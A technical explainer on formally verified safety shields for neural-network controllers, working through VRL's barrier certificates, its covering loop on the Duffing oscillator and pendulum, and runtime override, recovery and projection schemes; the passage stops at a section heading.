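Hilbert showed in 1888 that every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares in only three cases: polynomials in one variable, polynomials of degree 2, and polynomials of degree 4 in two variables. A pendulum with a linear plant model, a linear control program and a certificate of degree 4 falls under the third case, so the sum-of-squares test accepts every such certificate that meets the step condition over the whole plane. Most of VRL's other benchmarks lack this guarantee. Rounding in the solver can also cause the test to accept an invalid certificate or reject a valid one.

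The program may actually be unsafe. Simulation can establish this with a single run that starts in an allowed state and enters the unsafe set. The solver usually doesn't provide such a run. A model checker for ordinary software typically returns the steps that led to an error, but a failed search for E gives the user no state to examine.

A proof can also fail because of the network the program was modeled on. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) trained two kinds of network on a pendulum, one rewarded only for staying safe and the other also rewarded for keeping the pendulum moving. They fitted 50 linear programs to each kind. VRL's verification tool proved 35 of the 50 safe for the networks rewarded only for safety, and none for the others. A network that has learned to keep the pendulum swinging is a poor model for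 a linear program that must stay within limits. The experiment covers one small system, but it identifies a cause of failed proofs that raising the degree of E would not fix.

### Does the safe region have to be convex?

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The clear part of a road with a car parked in the middle is not convex, because a line from a point in front of the car to a point behind it passes through the car. A proof method that worked only for convex regions would exclude most obstacle-avoidance problems.

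Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit for Aegis, which verifies its programs by linear programming and so needs safe regions with flat faces and no holes. They argue that VRL has the same limit because its certificates must define convex regions for convex optimization to work. They are right about Aegis, but their argument about VRL confuses two kinds of convexity.

The VRL paper can cause this confusion because it calls E itself convex. Its footnote correctly states that if E₁ and E₂ both satisfy the three conditions, then so does any weighted average αE₁ + (1 − α)E₂ with α between 0 and 1. The set of valid coefficients is therefore convex, which is all the solver needs. In the one-variable example, the valid values of c₀ form an interval. The footnote implies nothing about the shape of the region where E ≤ 0.

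A region with a hole in it can satisfy the conditions. Imagine a plant that circles the origin at a constant distance r, with an obstacle filling r ≤ 1, an outer limit at r = 3, and start states between r = 1.5 and r = 2.5. The polynomial

E = (r² − 2)(r² − 8), where r² = x² + y²

has degree 4, is positive on the obstacle and beyond the outer limit, is negative on the start states, and never changes along a step. Its invariant is a ring.

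One of VRL's published certificates is also slightly non-convex. At ω = −0.36705, the first of the three polynomials for the 23-degree pendulum is about −0.22 at η = 0.04 and about −0.06 at η = 0.09, but about 0.04 at the midpoint, η = 0.065. The dent is far too small to affect the pendulum in practice, but it shows that the method can produce non-convex regions.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a self-driving car with an added obstacle, and report that the shield kept the car from colliding. This result is consistent with a non-convex safe region but doesn't prove that VRL found one, so it is weaker evidence than the dent. The paper doesn't give the obstacle's shape or position. If the obstacle stood against the edge of the road, the remaining space could still be convex. Even if it stood in the middle, the invariant might be a convex region that passes on one side, since a single linear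 program was enough for this benchmark.

VRL works only if polynomial inequalities can describe the unsafe set and a certificate of low enough degree to compute can exclude it. Each obstacle adds at least one condition for the solver, and a region with several holes generally needs a higher-degree certificate than a plain box. For a plant with many variables, the computation may be practically impossible. VRL's limit is still the amount of computation, whereas Aegis would need a different method of proof.

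### Reaching hundreds of variables

For a system with 896 variables, a polynomial template of degree 4 would have about 27 billion coefficients. Xiong and Jagannathan verified a system of this size without a polynomial template. Their method handles nonlinear plants only when a linear model with an error term can represent the plant.

The method computes *reachable sets*, the states the plant could be in after one step, two steps and so on. For s′ = 0.9s + w, with a disturbance w between −0.05 and 0.05, the starting interval from −1 to 1 becomes −0.95 to 0.95 after one step and −0.905 to 0.905 after two. With n variables, the same calculation multiplies n-by-n matrices, which have about 800,000 entries each when n is 896. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the program is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers.

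A single linear controller often fails this test, so Xiong and Jagannathan generate ten by running LQR with randomly altered cost functions and plant equations. They then search for a schedule that assigns one controller to each block of 100 steps. There are ten billion possible schedules over 1,000 steps, but the search discards groups of them at once, for example when one schedule's reachable set contains another's and so is no safer. It also stops early if a reachable set falls inside an earlier one from the same schedule. In the example with the disturbance, this happens after one step, since −0.95 to 0.95 lies inside −1 to 1.

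The method took about 2 seconds for a helicopter model with 28 variables and an average of 49 minutes for the system with 896. At 1,792 variables, it exceeded the one-hour limit. Xiong and Jagannathan compared the method with VRL's tool on 20 benchmarks, and VRL's tool found no verified controller within an hour on 13 of them.

The largest systems are easier to verify than their size suggests. The one with 896 variables consists of 32 independent copies of the helicopter, each with slightly different limits and responses to control. Xiong and Jagannathan say they could have verified each copy separately. The result still shows that the calculation works on large matrices. The largest system they verified whose parts might interact has 28 variables, ten more than VRL's largest.

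The guarantee is also weaker than VRL's because the theorem covers only 500 or 1,000 steps, depending on the benchmark, while VRL's invariants hold for unlimited time. The argument might extend to unlimited time if the plant's equations don't change and a reachable set falls inside an earlier one, but the published theorem doesn't include this extension.

The formula for the reachable set may also mishandle the disturbance. As printed, it multiplies a single value of w by a sum of matrices, as though the same disturbance occurred at every step. A disturbance that changes direction can push the state farther from zero. Under s′ = −0.9s + w, a constant w of 0.05 pushes the state only about 0.026 away from zero in the long run, but one that alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 pushes it 0.5 away. If the software follows the formula literally, some of its reachable sets are too small.

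In the experiments, the fully verified shields allowed no violations during training on any benchmark. Xiong and Jagannathan also offer a version for larger disturbances that proves only a lower bound on the probability of safety. On the pendulum, with an average bound of 0.97, this version allowed 13 violations during training, compared with 1,890 without a shield. Shi and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because its shields occasionally let unsafe commands through. This is true of the probabilistic version. The published results contain no such case for the fully verified version, though the doubt about the disturbance remains.

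Another way to avoid the growth in monomials is to make E a neural network. Manganaris and colleagues list learning certificate functions among the established approaches to verifying learned controllers. Shi and colleagues describe this approach as a loop in which one component trains a candidate certificate and another searches for states that violate one of the conditions. Those states then guide the next round of training. For plants with random disturbances, the certificate is often a *supermartingale*, a function whose expected value does not rise from one step to the next, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

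A network can represent shapes that would require a polynomial of very high degree, but the search for one is no longer convex. Checking the conditions for every state then requires verifying a neural network, which VRL used polynomials to avoid. Recent proofs about neural controllers, such as those of Song and colleagues, show that this is now sometimes feasible. For a shield whose program is a line of arithmetic and whose plant has only a few variables, a polynomial of degree 4 is still much simpler to verify and evaluate.

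## Splitting the start states when one program is not enough

When a proof fails, VRL fits another program using a smaller set of start states. Zhu and colleagues do this with a loop that chooses which states to try and stops once the proved regions together cover the whole start set.

### The covering loop

```
pairs = []                                     # 1
while some start state s0 is in no invariant:  # 2
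    r = diameter(start_states)                 # 3
    repeat:
        patch = start states within r of s0    # 4
        program = fit(network, patch)          # 5
        invariant = prove(program, patch)      # 6
        if invariant exists:
            pairs.append(program, invariant)   # 7
            break
        r = r / 2                              # 8
return pairs
```

At first there are no invariants, so line 2 picks a start state at random. The patch in line 4 is a box around that state, cut off at the edges of the start set. Since r begins at the full diameter, the first attempt always covers every start state.

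Line 5 runs the random search for coefficients and line 6 searches for a barrier certificate, both using the patch instead of the full start set. A smaller patch relaxes only the start condition, because the unsafe states and the step condition stay the same, but it also lets the random search fit a program to a narrower range of situations. After a failure, line 8 halves r and the loop fits a new program from scratch.

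After a success, the loop counts every start state inside the new invariant as covered, including those outside the patch. It then returns to line 2, where Z3, a solver that decides whether a set of formulas has a solution, looks for a start state at which all the certificates found so far are positive. If Z3 finds one, the loop continues from that state with r reset to the full diameter. If Z3 proves that none exists, every start state is covered and the loop ends.

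In VRL, Zhu and colleagues call the state in line 2 a counterexample, meaning a start state that no invariant contains yet. The programs found so far may still be safe from that state. In most program synthesis, a counterexample is an input on which the candidate program goes wrong, and a programmer can replay it to watch the failure. Shi and colleagues also use uncovered start states as counterexamples in Aegis, but to adjust a single program instead of adding another.

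### The Duffing oscillator in full

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop on the Duffing oscillator, a damped spring that stiffens as it stretches. Its state is a position x and a velocity y, and the controller applies a force a:

- rate of change of x: y
- rate of change of y: −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The start states are those with |x| ≤ 2.5 and |y| ≤ 2. A state is unsafe if |x| or |y| exceeds 5. The program's sketch is θ₁x + θ₂y, and the invariant's template has degree 4.

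The loop first picks the state (−0.46, −0.36). If the diameter is the diagonal of the start box, r begins at about 6.4. Halving it to 3.2 changes nothing, because a box of that size around a state so near the middle still contains every start state. (The second attempt isn't wasted, since the random search may return a different program.) The next halving gives a patch from −2.06 to 1.14 in x and from −1.96 to 1.24 in y. On some patch smaller than the full start set, the loop succeeds with

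P₁(x, y) = 0.39x − 1.41y

and the invariant φ₁, which is the set of states where E₁ ≤ 0:

E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680

This invariant does not contain the start state (2.249, 2), where E₁ is about +1,130. That state becomes the next counterexample, and around it the loop finds

P₂(x, y) = 0.88x − 2.34y

with the invariant φ₂, where E₂ ≤ 0:

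E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619

At the counterexample E₂ is about −164, so φ₂ contains it. The corners of the start set divide evenly between the two invariants:

| Start state (x, y) | E₁ | E₂ | Invariant that contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.249, 2) | +1,129 | −164 | φ₂ |
| (2.5, 2) | +1,678 | −7 | φ₂ |
| (2.5, −2) | +561 | −105 | φ₂ |
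| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | +105 | φ₁ |
| (−2.5, −2) | −1 | +213 | φ₁ |

A short calculation covers the states between the four corners. For any fixed x between −2.5 and 0, E₁ curves upward in y across the start set, so it is largest at y = 2 or y = −2, and it is negative along both of those edges. The same holds for E₂ when x is between 0 and 2.5. So φ₁ contains the left half of the start set and φ₂ contains the right half, and the loop stops because together they cover the set.

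Zhu and colleagues print these coefficients to one decimal place. Rounding can shift a value at a corner by up to about 9, so the −1 and the −7 in the table could be slightly positive or slightly more negative for the exact polynomials. The printed E₁ also has no y⁴ term. At the state (0, −40), which is far outside the limits, it is about −17,200, which wrongly marks the state as safe. A y⁴ coefficient of 0.04 would round to zero, yet it would add 102,400 there and make E₁ positive. Anyone rebuilding this shield should use unrounded coefficients, or at least test the limits on x and y separately.

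The finished program joins the two pairs:

```
def P_oscillator(x, y):
    if E1(x, y) <= 0:
        return 0.39*x - 1.41*y
    elif E2(x, y) <= 0:
        return 0.88*x - 2.34*y
    else:
        abort()
```

### Why the combined program is safe

Switching between two safe controllers can be unsafe, because one could carry the plant to a state from which the other cannot recover. The combined program's conditions prevent this. Suppose the current state is in φ₁ or φ₂ or both.

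- If it is in φ₁, the program applies P₁. Since φ₁ is an inductive invariant under P₁, the next state is in φ₁.
- If it is in φ₂ but not φ₁, the program applies P₂, and for the same reason the next state is in φ₂.

In both cases the next state is in φ₁ or φ₂, so the plant never leaves their union. Z3 has confirmed that the union contains every start state, and neither invariant contains an unsafe state. The union is therefore an inductive invariant of the combined program, which never reaches the "abort" line. The same proof works for any number of branches.

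It also limits how often the program can switch. Once the state enters φ₁, it stays there for as long as the program is in control, so the oscillator's program switches at most once, from P₂ to P₁. A program with k branches switches at most k − 1 times. (With the network in control, the state can pass from one invariant to another more freely.)

The conditions have to be the invariants themselves. The simpler rule "if x ≤ 0, use P₁, otherwise P₂" could replace both polynomial tests for the start states, since φ₁ contains the left half of the start set and φ₂ the right half. But an oscillator that starts on the right can swing across to the left, where this rule would switch it to P₁. According to the printed coefficients, the state (0, −3.85) is in φ₂ and outside φ₁, so no proof would cover what P₁ does from there. The simpler rule might still be safe, but it would need its own proof.

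### Did the oscillator need two programs?

Zhu and colleagues write that neither program by itself enforces safety from every start state. Their invariants don't prove that either program does, but a simpler proof using the oscillator's energy shows that P₂ does.

Under P₂, the velocity changes at the rate −2.94y − 0.12x − x³. Define

V = ½y² + 0.06x² + ¼x⁴

In continuous time V changes at the rate −2.94y², so it never rises. Its largest value on the start set is 12.14, at the corners. V is above 12.5 in every unsafe state, because a velocity beyond 5 contributes more than ½ × 5² = 12.5 and a position beyond 5 gives far more. So V − 12.3 is at most zero on the start states, positive on the unsafe states and never increasing, which makes it a barrier certificate of degree 4 for P₂ from the whole start set. With time steps of 0.01 seconds, V can rise very slightly as the oscillator turns around,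 but adding a small x³y term corrects for this without using up the margin.

P₁ is also safe when started from the counterexample that led the loop to replace it. Its energy function, ½y² + 0.305x² + ¼x⁴, is about 9.9 at (2.249, 2), and reaching a speed of 5 would again require at least 12.5.

The loop missed this because it never tried P₂ on the full start set. It must have found P₂ on a smaller patch, since φ₂ leaves out both left-hand corners, and then only checked whether φ₁ and φ₂ together covered every start state. It would be sensible to retry the proof on the full start set each time a program passes on a patch. Each retry takes one more solver call and no extra queries to the network. The published verification times suggest that this would take well under a minute for a system with two variables.

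The pendulum with the 23-degree limit raises the same doubt. Its program has three branches:

- −17.28η − 10.09ω
- −17.34η − 10.74ω
- −25.79η − 16.25ω

The first two are almost the same formula. Evaluating the printed invariants with angles in radians shows that the first contains only the corner of the start set where the pendulum leans left and moves left, and the second contains only the corner where it leans left and moves right. The third contains both corners where it leans right.

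But a pendulum behaves the same way on either side, and reversing the signs of η and ω reverses the output of a linear program without a constant. The mirror image of the third invariant is therefore also an invariant of the third program, and it contains both left-hand corners. So the third program is safe when starting from any of the four corners. Some states in the middle, such as an upright pendulum moving at 20 degrees per second, are in neither the third invariant nor its mirror image. Zhu and colleagues say it is difficult, if not impossible, to derive a single safe linear program for this task. Judging by the invariants they print, it is probably possible.

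### Branch counts and synthesis times

This table covers the four benchmarks that needed more than one program and the slowest of the other eleven:

| Benchmark | Variables | Branches | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 67 s |
| Pendulum, 23-degree limit | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s |
| CartPole | 4 | 4 | 998 s |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 609 s |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s |

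The number of branches alone doesn't explain the times. The quadcopter needed two branches but took less time than several simpler benchmarks that needed only one program. If the pendulum's three successful proofs each took about 23 seconds, as in the test of different degrees, they account for only about 70 of the 1,107 seconds, and the rest would have gone into fitting programs and failed attempts. The paper doesn't report how many attempts failed, which would be the most useful number for predicting how long a new system will take.

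The number of branches does not measure how hard a plant is to control. The eight-car platoon needed one program, while the four-car platoon needed four. This may be partly because their limits differ, but the choice of counterexample and the random search also affect the count. A run with different random numbers might give a different count, and the paper gives only one per benchmark. Shi and colleagues found a single linear program for a cart-pole with the same limits on position and angle, plus two limits on speed, but they checked it on a linear model and may have used different start states.

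So a branch count is best read as an upper limit on the number of programs a task needs. Extra branches don't weaken the guarantee, but they give the shield more polynomials to evaluate and make the program longer to read.

### When the loop does not finish

Everything the loop returns has a proof, but Zhu and colleagues point out that the loop may never stop. This can happen in two ways.

The loop can keep halving the patch around one start state. Suppose the designer of the 23-degree pendulum extends the start set to include a lean of 22.9 degrees with an outward velocity of 20 degrees per second. After one step of 0.01 seconds, the angle is 23.1 degrees, which is over the limit, whatever the controller does. No invariant can contain that state, so no patch around it can be verified, however small. After 20 halvings, r is about a millionth of its first value and the loop is no closer to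 a proof.

The procedure can also keep succeeding on patches that are too small. If each success covered only a patch a quarter as wide as the start set, two variables would require at least 16 patches and eight variables at least 65,536. This did not happen in the benchmarks because invariants usually extend well beyond their patches, as both of the oscillator's do. The problem is most likely where the start set comes close to states from which no program can keep the system safe, because the invariants have little room to extend there.

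In practice, the user sets a minimum value for r and a time limit, then examines the start state where the loop got stuck. The cause may be a weak sketch, an unsafe network, or one of two other possibilities. Simulating several controllers from that state helps to tell them apart.

| What happens in simulation | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Even the strongest correction comes too late | No controller can save this start state | Take the state out of the start set, loosen the limits, or install a stronger actuator |
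| The network fails but another controller succeeds | The network is a bad model to imitate here | Retrain it, or get the program another way, such as by LQR |
| The network stays safe but the fitted programs fail | The program's sketch is too weak, or the search stopped at poor coefficients | Run the search again, then try a richer sketch |
| The fitted programs stay safe but the solver finds no certificate | The invariant's template is too narrow, or the step condition too strict | Raise the degree, or impose the step condition only within the limits |

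It makes sense to rule out the first row before working on the others, since no sketch or template can help with a hopeless state. For a pendulum, a few lines of code can apply the largest allowed push toward upright and check whether the angle still crosses the limit. The last row is the hardest to confirm, because safe simulations don't prove that a certificate exists.

Even if the loop does not finish, the pairs it has stored form a safe program for every start state their invariants contain. This partial program is enough if the plant's owner can guarantee that the plant starts in one of those states, for example by evaluating the invariants before switching it on.

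### LQR-trees

Robotics researchers had covered a set of states with many small controllers ten years earlier. Tedrake (2009), in *LQR-Trees*, aimed to bring a system to a goal from every state that could reach it, and tested the method on a pendulum with a weak motor. The motor may have to swing the pendulum back and forth to get it to the top, and no single linear controller can do this from every state.

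The method starts at the goal, the upright position, where it computes an LQR controller and a *funnel*, a region from which that controller provably brings the pendulum upright. Next it draws random states and discards any that are already in a funnel. From each remaining state, it plans a path to the existing tree, places LQR controllers along the path and computes a funnel for each. The proofs use sum-of-squares programming, as in VRL.

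Both methods pick an uncovered state, build a controller for it, verify a region around it and repeat, but they prove different things. A funnel shows that the pendulum will reach the goal, though the method has no set of unsafe states to avoid on the way. A VRL invariant shows that the plant will never enter an unsafe state, but a pendulum that wobbled forever without settling would satisfy it. Each funnel along a path only has to deliver the pendulum into the next one, so it can be small and its controller needs to work only briefly, whereas each VRL invariant has to contain the plant forever on its own. This may be part of the reason why Tedrake used 104 nodes in one run on the pendulum, and 146 on average, while VRL's programs have at most four branches.

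LQR-trees stop when 1,000 random states in a row all lie in existing funnels. This is strong evidence of coverage, but like 1,000 safe test runs of a network, it can miss a small gap. VRL's final check by Z3 leaves no such gap. However, sampling takes little computation in any number of dimensions, while the worst-case running time of an exact check on polynomials rises very steeply with the number of variables.

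LQR-trees handle the search better in two respects. First, when the path planner can't reach a random state, the method sets that state aside and draws another, so one unreachable state doesn't hold up the rest. Second, the solver looks for the largest funnel of a given shape, whereas VRL accepts the first invariant that contains the patch, and larger regions mean fewer pieces. VRL could adopt both ideas if it reported any start states it set aside, because its guarantee would not cover them.

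Reist, Preiswerk and Tedrake describe a later variant that avoids the heavy computation of sum-of-squares programming by estimating the funnels from simulations. Simulations do not prove that the funnels are correct, so a shield built on these funnels would lose the guarantee that the union proof provides.

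## Overriding the network at run time

While the plant runs, VRL's shield tests the network's actions against the invariants that the synthesis loop produced, and replaces any action that fails with one from the synthesized programs.

### The rule and its proof

For a program with two branches, such as the one for the Duffing oscillator, the rule is:

```
def shield(s, a):                          # a = the network's action
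    s_next = plant_model(s, a)
    if E1(s_next) <= 0 or E2(s_next) <= 0:
        return a
    return P(s)                            # P picks its branch from s
```

The test uses the state that the network's action would lead to, while P's branch depends on the current state. An implementation that confuses these states could apply a formula outside its invariant, where no proof covers it.

Write φ for the union of the invariants and F(s, a) for the next state according to the plant model. The argument that kept the pendulum inside its invariant also works for this union, on two assumptions:

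- The plant starts in φ.
- The prediction is right, so that from state s under action a the plant really moves to F(s, a).

Each step from a state in φ then ends in φ, whether the shield applies a or P(s), so by induction the plant never leaves φ.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the same argument for a family of methods. Each method requires a safe starting state and, from every provably safe state, at least one action that leads to another provably safe state. In VRL that action is P(s), so the shield always has an action to apply.

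### One step on the Duffing oscillator

Take the oscillator at (2.5, 2), a corner of its start set, where it is moving outward. E₂ is about −6.6 there, so the state is inside the second invariant but close to its edge. The velocity changes at the rate

−0.6 × 2 − 2.5 − 2.5³ + a = −19.325 + a

After one step of 0.01 seconds, the position is 2.5 + 0.01 × 2 = 2.52 and the velocity is 2 + 0.01 × (−19.325 + a). Within a single step, the force a affects only the velocity.

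| Force | Source | Next state | E₂ there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Network | (2.52, 1.807) | −22 | Passes |
| +30 | Network | (2.52, 2.107) | +26 | Rejected |
| −2.48 | Program | (2.52, 1.782) | −26 | Replaces +30 |

E₁ is about +1,800 after the push of +30, so the first invariant doesn't contain that state either. The replacement comes from the second program, 0.88 × 2.5 − 2.34 × 2 = −2.48. By the same arithmetic, the shield accepts an outward push of up to about +14. (The published coefficients carry only one decimal place. That could shift the +14 noticeably, but it can't change the results in the table.)

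The push of +30 was safe. Even if held forever, it would only move the spring's resting point to x = 3, where the restoring force 3 + 3³ equals 30. An energy calculation shows that the oscillator would then stay below 3.6 in position and 3.3 in speed, well within the limits of 5. The shield rejects the push anyway because it cannot verify that the network's later actions will be harmless.

### When the next state is uncertain

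VRL's proof can cover a bounded disturbance, such as a bend in the road, but the runtime rule in Zhu and colleagues' paper still predicts only one next state. To keep the guarantee under a disturbance, the shield has to check that every possible next state lies in φ.

Suppose the network proposes +10 at (2.5, 2). With no disturbance, E₂ at the next state is about −7 and the action passes. Now let a disturbance add up to 10 units of force in either direction. The total force could be anything from 0 to +20, and E₂ ranges from about −22 to about +9, so the shield has to reject +10. (The second invariant was only ever proved for the undisturbed oscillator, so this example illustrates the test and nothing more.)

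Checking the two extremes is enough here because E₂ increases with the velocity throughout that range. With several disturbances at once, the shield would have to solve a new optimization problem every hundredth of a second to find the largest value of a polynomial. Enclosing the possible next states in a simple shape and checking that shape takes less computation.

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, took this approach in REVEL, which keeps a network safe while it is still training. Its rule is:

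if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, apply f(s); otherwise apply g(s)

Here f is the network, g is a verified program and P#(s, a) is a set containing every state that could follow action a in state s. Anderson and colleagues built P# by hand for each of their ten benchmarks, for example by replacing a trigonometric function with straight-line upper and lower bounds. If the bounds are correct, the set includes every state the plant could reach, but it may also include states the plant could never reach, which causes some needless interventions.

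REVEL also updates the shield as the network learns. It starts from a program that a person wrote and verified, trains the network under that shield, and then fits a new piecewise-linear program to the shielded network and proves it safe. Anderson and colleagues repeated this cycle five times in each training run. REVEL outperformed a fixed shield on four of the ten benchmarks. In one task, where a robot has to go around an obstacle, the robot's path bends visibly where the fixed shield takes over but is smooth under REVEL.

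Anderson and colleagues report no count or rate of interventions, so that bend is the closest thing in the paper to a measurement of shield use. In their theory, they assume an upper limit ζ on the probability that the shield acts. Their bound on how far the learned programs fall short of the best possible program gets worse as ζ grows. When the program chooses the action, the outcome doesn't depend on the network, so the network learns nothing useful from that step.

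On eight of the ten benchmarks, building shields took an average of 87 percent of REVEL's training time. It took far less on the other two, which had simple safety conditions. REVEL's guarantee in these experiments is narrower than VRL's because it covers a fixed number of steps from any state in φ rather than unlimited time.

### When the network repeats a rejected action

VRL's shield has no memory. After an override, the network chooses again 0.01 seconds later, from a state that has barely changed. If the network's output varies smoothly with the state, it will probably propose almost the same action.

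The table below follows the oscillator from (2.5, 2) with a network that always outputs +30.

| Step | State before the step | E₂ predicted for +30 | Force applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.500, 2.000) | +26 | −2.48 |
| 2 | (2.520, 1.782) | +3 | −1.95 |
| 3 | (2.538, 1.567) | −17 | +30 |
| 4 | (2.553, 1.668) | +10 | −1.66 |
| 5 | (2.570, 1.450) | −9 | +30 |
| 6 | (2.585, 1.545) | +16 | −1.34 |

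From the third step on, the force jumps by more than 30 units every hundredth of a second, which control engineers call *chattering*. It happens because two corrections take the state far enough inside the invariant for +30 to pass, and one push then takes it back to the edge. With unrounded coefficients the switches might fall on slightly different steps, but the cause would be the same.

The proof still holds, because every state in the table is in φ. On real hardware, though, chattering wears out motors and valves. A motor may also be too slow to follow the rapid switching. The plant then doesn't receive the force the shield used in its prediction, and the second assumption of the proof fails.

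Zhu and colleagues saw repeated overrides on the eight-car platoon. After a correction, the network took another unsafe action at the next step, which the program also had to correct. The platoon reached a state the network could handle only after several corrections. They report that every state in which the shield intervened on this benchmark was truly unsafe, so the repetition came from the network, not from an overcautious invariant. On their 18-variable oscillator, the network on its own often moved back and forth across the safety limit, and the shield had to intervene far more often than on any other benchmark.

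The *Simplex architecture*, an older design, deals with chattering directly. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running plant. It pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simple, trusted one. A monitor switches to the trusted controller when the plant nears the edge of the region where that controller can keep it safe. The unverified controller regains control only when an operator decides to hand it back or the state meets a stricter condition.

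On the Duffing oscillator, one could let P₂ keep control until E₂ falls to −100. After the first override, this takes seven steps. A network that still outputs +30 then gets about six steps before the next override, so the force changes direction every 0.06 or 0.07 seconds instead of on almost every step. The safety proof doesn't change, since P₂ keeps the plant in φ for as long as it is in control. Performance drops, because P₂ also acts on steps where the network's choice would have been fine. The right gap between the two thresholds depends on how fast the actuator can respond.

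Waiting for an operator makes sense if the new controller has a bug that engineers need to repair. But waiting would lose most of the benefit of a network that is only occasionally wrong.

### Accepting actions that the program can recover from

VRL replaced the push of +30 although the oscillator could easily have recovered from it. *Model predictive shielding*, which Osbert Bastani published in 2021, tests directly whether the system can recover. The shield simulates one step under the network's action and then up to N steps under the trusted controller. It accepts the action if the simulated path avoids every unsafe state and ends in the invariant.

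After the push of +30 at (2.5, 2), E₂ is +26. It falls to about +5 after one step of P₂ and about −13 after a second. The path stays far from the limits and re-enters the invariant in two steps, so a model predictive shield with N = 2 or more accepts an action that VRL rejects.

The proof is nearly the same, but the induction hypothesis changes from "the plant is in φ" to "P can bring the plant back to φ within N steps without entering an unsafe state". If an action passes the check, the simulation has just shown that this holds for the next state. If it fails, the shield applies P's action instead, which is the next step on a route back to φ that the shield has already checked.

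The extra freedom takes more computation. VRL simulates one step for each decision, while this method simulates up to N + 1. Aegis simulates nothing and only compares the network's action with the program's. Disturbances make the difference larger, because the simulated path becomes a set of possible paths that widens with each step and may soon reach the unsafe states.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) adapted the method to plants whose equations are unknown. The shield learns a statistical model from data that predicts ellipsoids of likely states instead of single states. The shield allows an action if all the ellipsoids avoid the unsafe states and the last one lies inside the invariant. The user still has to supply a backup controller and an invariant for it.

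Goodall tested the learned-model version on ten tasks, alongside Bastani's method and a newer variant called Dynamic MPS. At the end of training, none of the three had a safety violation on any task, though the learned-model version had some early on, before its model became accurate. Their scores are harder to compare because Bastani's method and Dynamic MPS, which need exact equations, ran without noise or disturbances.

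The results show that shielding can reduce performance or override the network entirely. In one task, a cart has to balance a pole while moving at a target speed. The three shielded methods scored 31, 43 and 65 on average. Constrained Policy Optimization, a training method that limits violations only on average, scored 152 and was safe in 98 percent of cases. On a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, Goodall's shield intervened at every step. The robot never fell and earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the network had no influence on it. Goodall attributes this to the backup controller and the small invariant. A recovery test can enlarge the region where the network acts freely, but only to include states from which the backup controller can bring the plant back.

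Goodall also derives lower bounds of 0.90 to 0.99 on the probability of safety by adding up a small risk for each step. These bounds look too optimistic because Goodall sizes each ellipsoid using the normal distribution for one variable, although the ellipsoids have several dimensions. For the cart-pole's four variables and a stated risk of 1 in 100,000, such an ellipsoid leaves out about 1 state in 900. The clean record at the end of training is a measurement, so it doesn't depend on this calculation.

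### Changing the action as little as possible

When an action fails, VRL discards it and applies P's action, however different the two are. *Projection* keeps as much of the network's choice as it can. It solves

minimize the distance between â and a, subject to F(s, â) being in φ

and applies the solution â. For the push of +30, the nearest safe action is about +14. If the network keeps proposing +30, projection gives forces of between +10 and +11 on the next two steps. The force no longer swings between extremes, so projection avoids the chattering in the table above. But it intervenes on every one of these steps, and each time it leaves the oscillator exactly on the edge of the invariant, where a small error in the model is enough to put it outside.

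Projection still requires a program like P, or at least a proof that every state in φ has a safe action. Without either, the minimization might have no solution.

For the oscillator, computing â means finding a root of a polynomial in one unknown. With several actuators and an invariant of degree 4, the constraint may not be convex, and a solver might not find the nearest safe action in time. Practical versions therefore use constraints that are easier to handle, and Krasowski and colleagues describe two main kinds. *Control barrier functions* limit how fast the state may approach the edge of the safe region. If the plant's equations are linear in the action, this gives a quadratic program, a type of convex problem that solvers handle quickly. *Model predictive control* plans a whole sequence of actions that ends in an invariant. If it finds no plan at some step, it continues with the previous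 one.

Krasowski and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of replacement and projection. They trained networks to balance a pendulum and to stabilize a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. All the shields used the same safe set, and every shielded run was safe. On the quadrotor, replacement led to more reward than projection on average and intervened significantly less often.

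This is good evidence for training but isn't conclusive for a finished network. The main comparison replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, which helps a network explore while it learns. A finished network gains nothing from exploration, and random actions are a poor way to control a quadcopter. The lower intervention rate may still carry over, because an action from the interior of the safe set tends to leave the plant farther from the edge than a projected one. Krasowski and colleagues, citing work by Fisac and colleagues, similarly argue that steering directly away from danger performs better than projection when the real plant is uncertain.

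The benchmark also tested subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the shield acted, to discourage networks from repeatedly proposing rejected actions. This gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Using the penalty with a fixed backup controller was one of the best-performing combinations and was simple to implement. The penalty requires further training, so it doesn't help someone who has bought a finished controller.

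*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) builds projection into the network itself. It represents the safe outputs as a union of flat-sided regions, which can describe a road with an obstacle in the middle. A second, smaller network estimates which region is nearest, and a quadratic program then projects the output onto that region. If the estimate is wrong, the action is still safe but farther from the original than necessary. The projection is also applied during training, so the network learns to perform well with it. Chung and Kousik report 100 percent safety on verified sets for double integrators, which model a point that a force pushes along a line. These are among the simplest systems in control, so the result shows that the construction works but not how it scales.

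For a finished network, it makes sense to try VRL's rule first. It needs one prediction and a few polynomial evaluations, and it works for any plant that has an invariant. If the logs show rapid switching, a separate condition for returning control to the network is easy to add. Simulating the recovery is worth the computation when the invariant is much smaller than the region the program can handle. Projection suits plants whose equations are linear in the action and whose hardware can't tolerate sudden changes of force.

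### Starting outside the invariant

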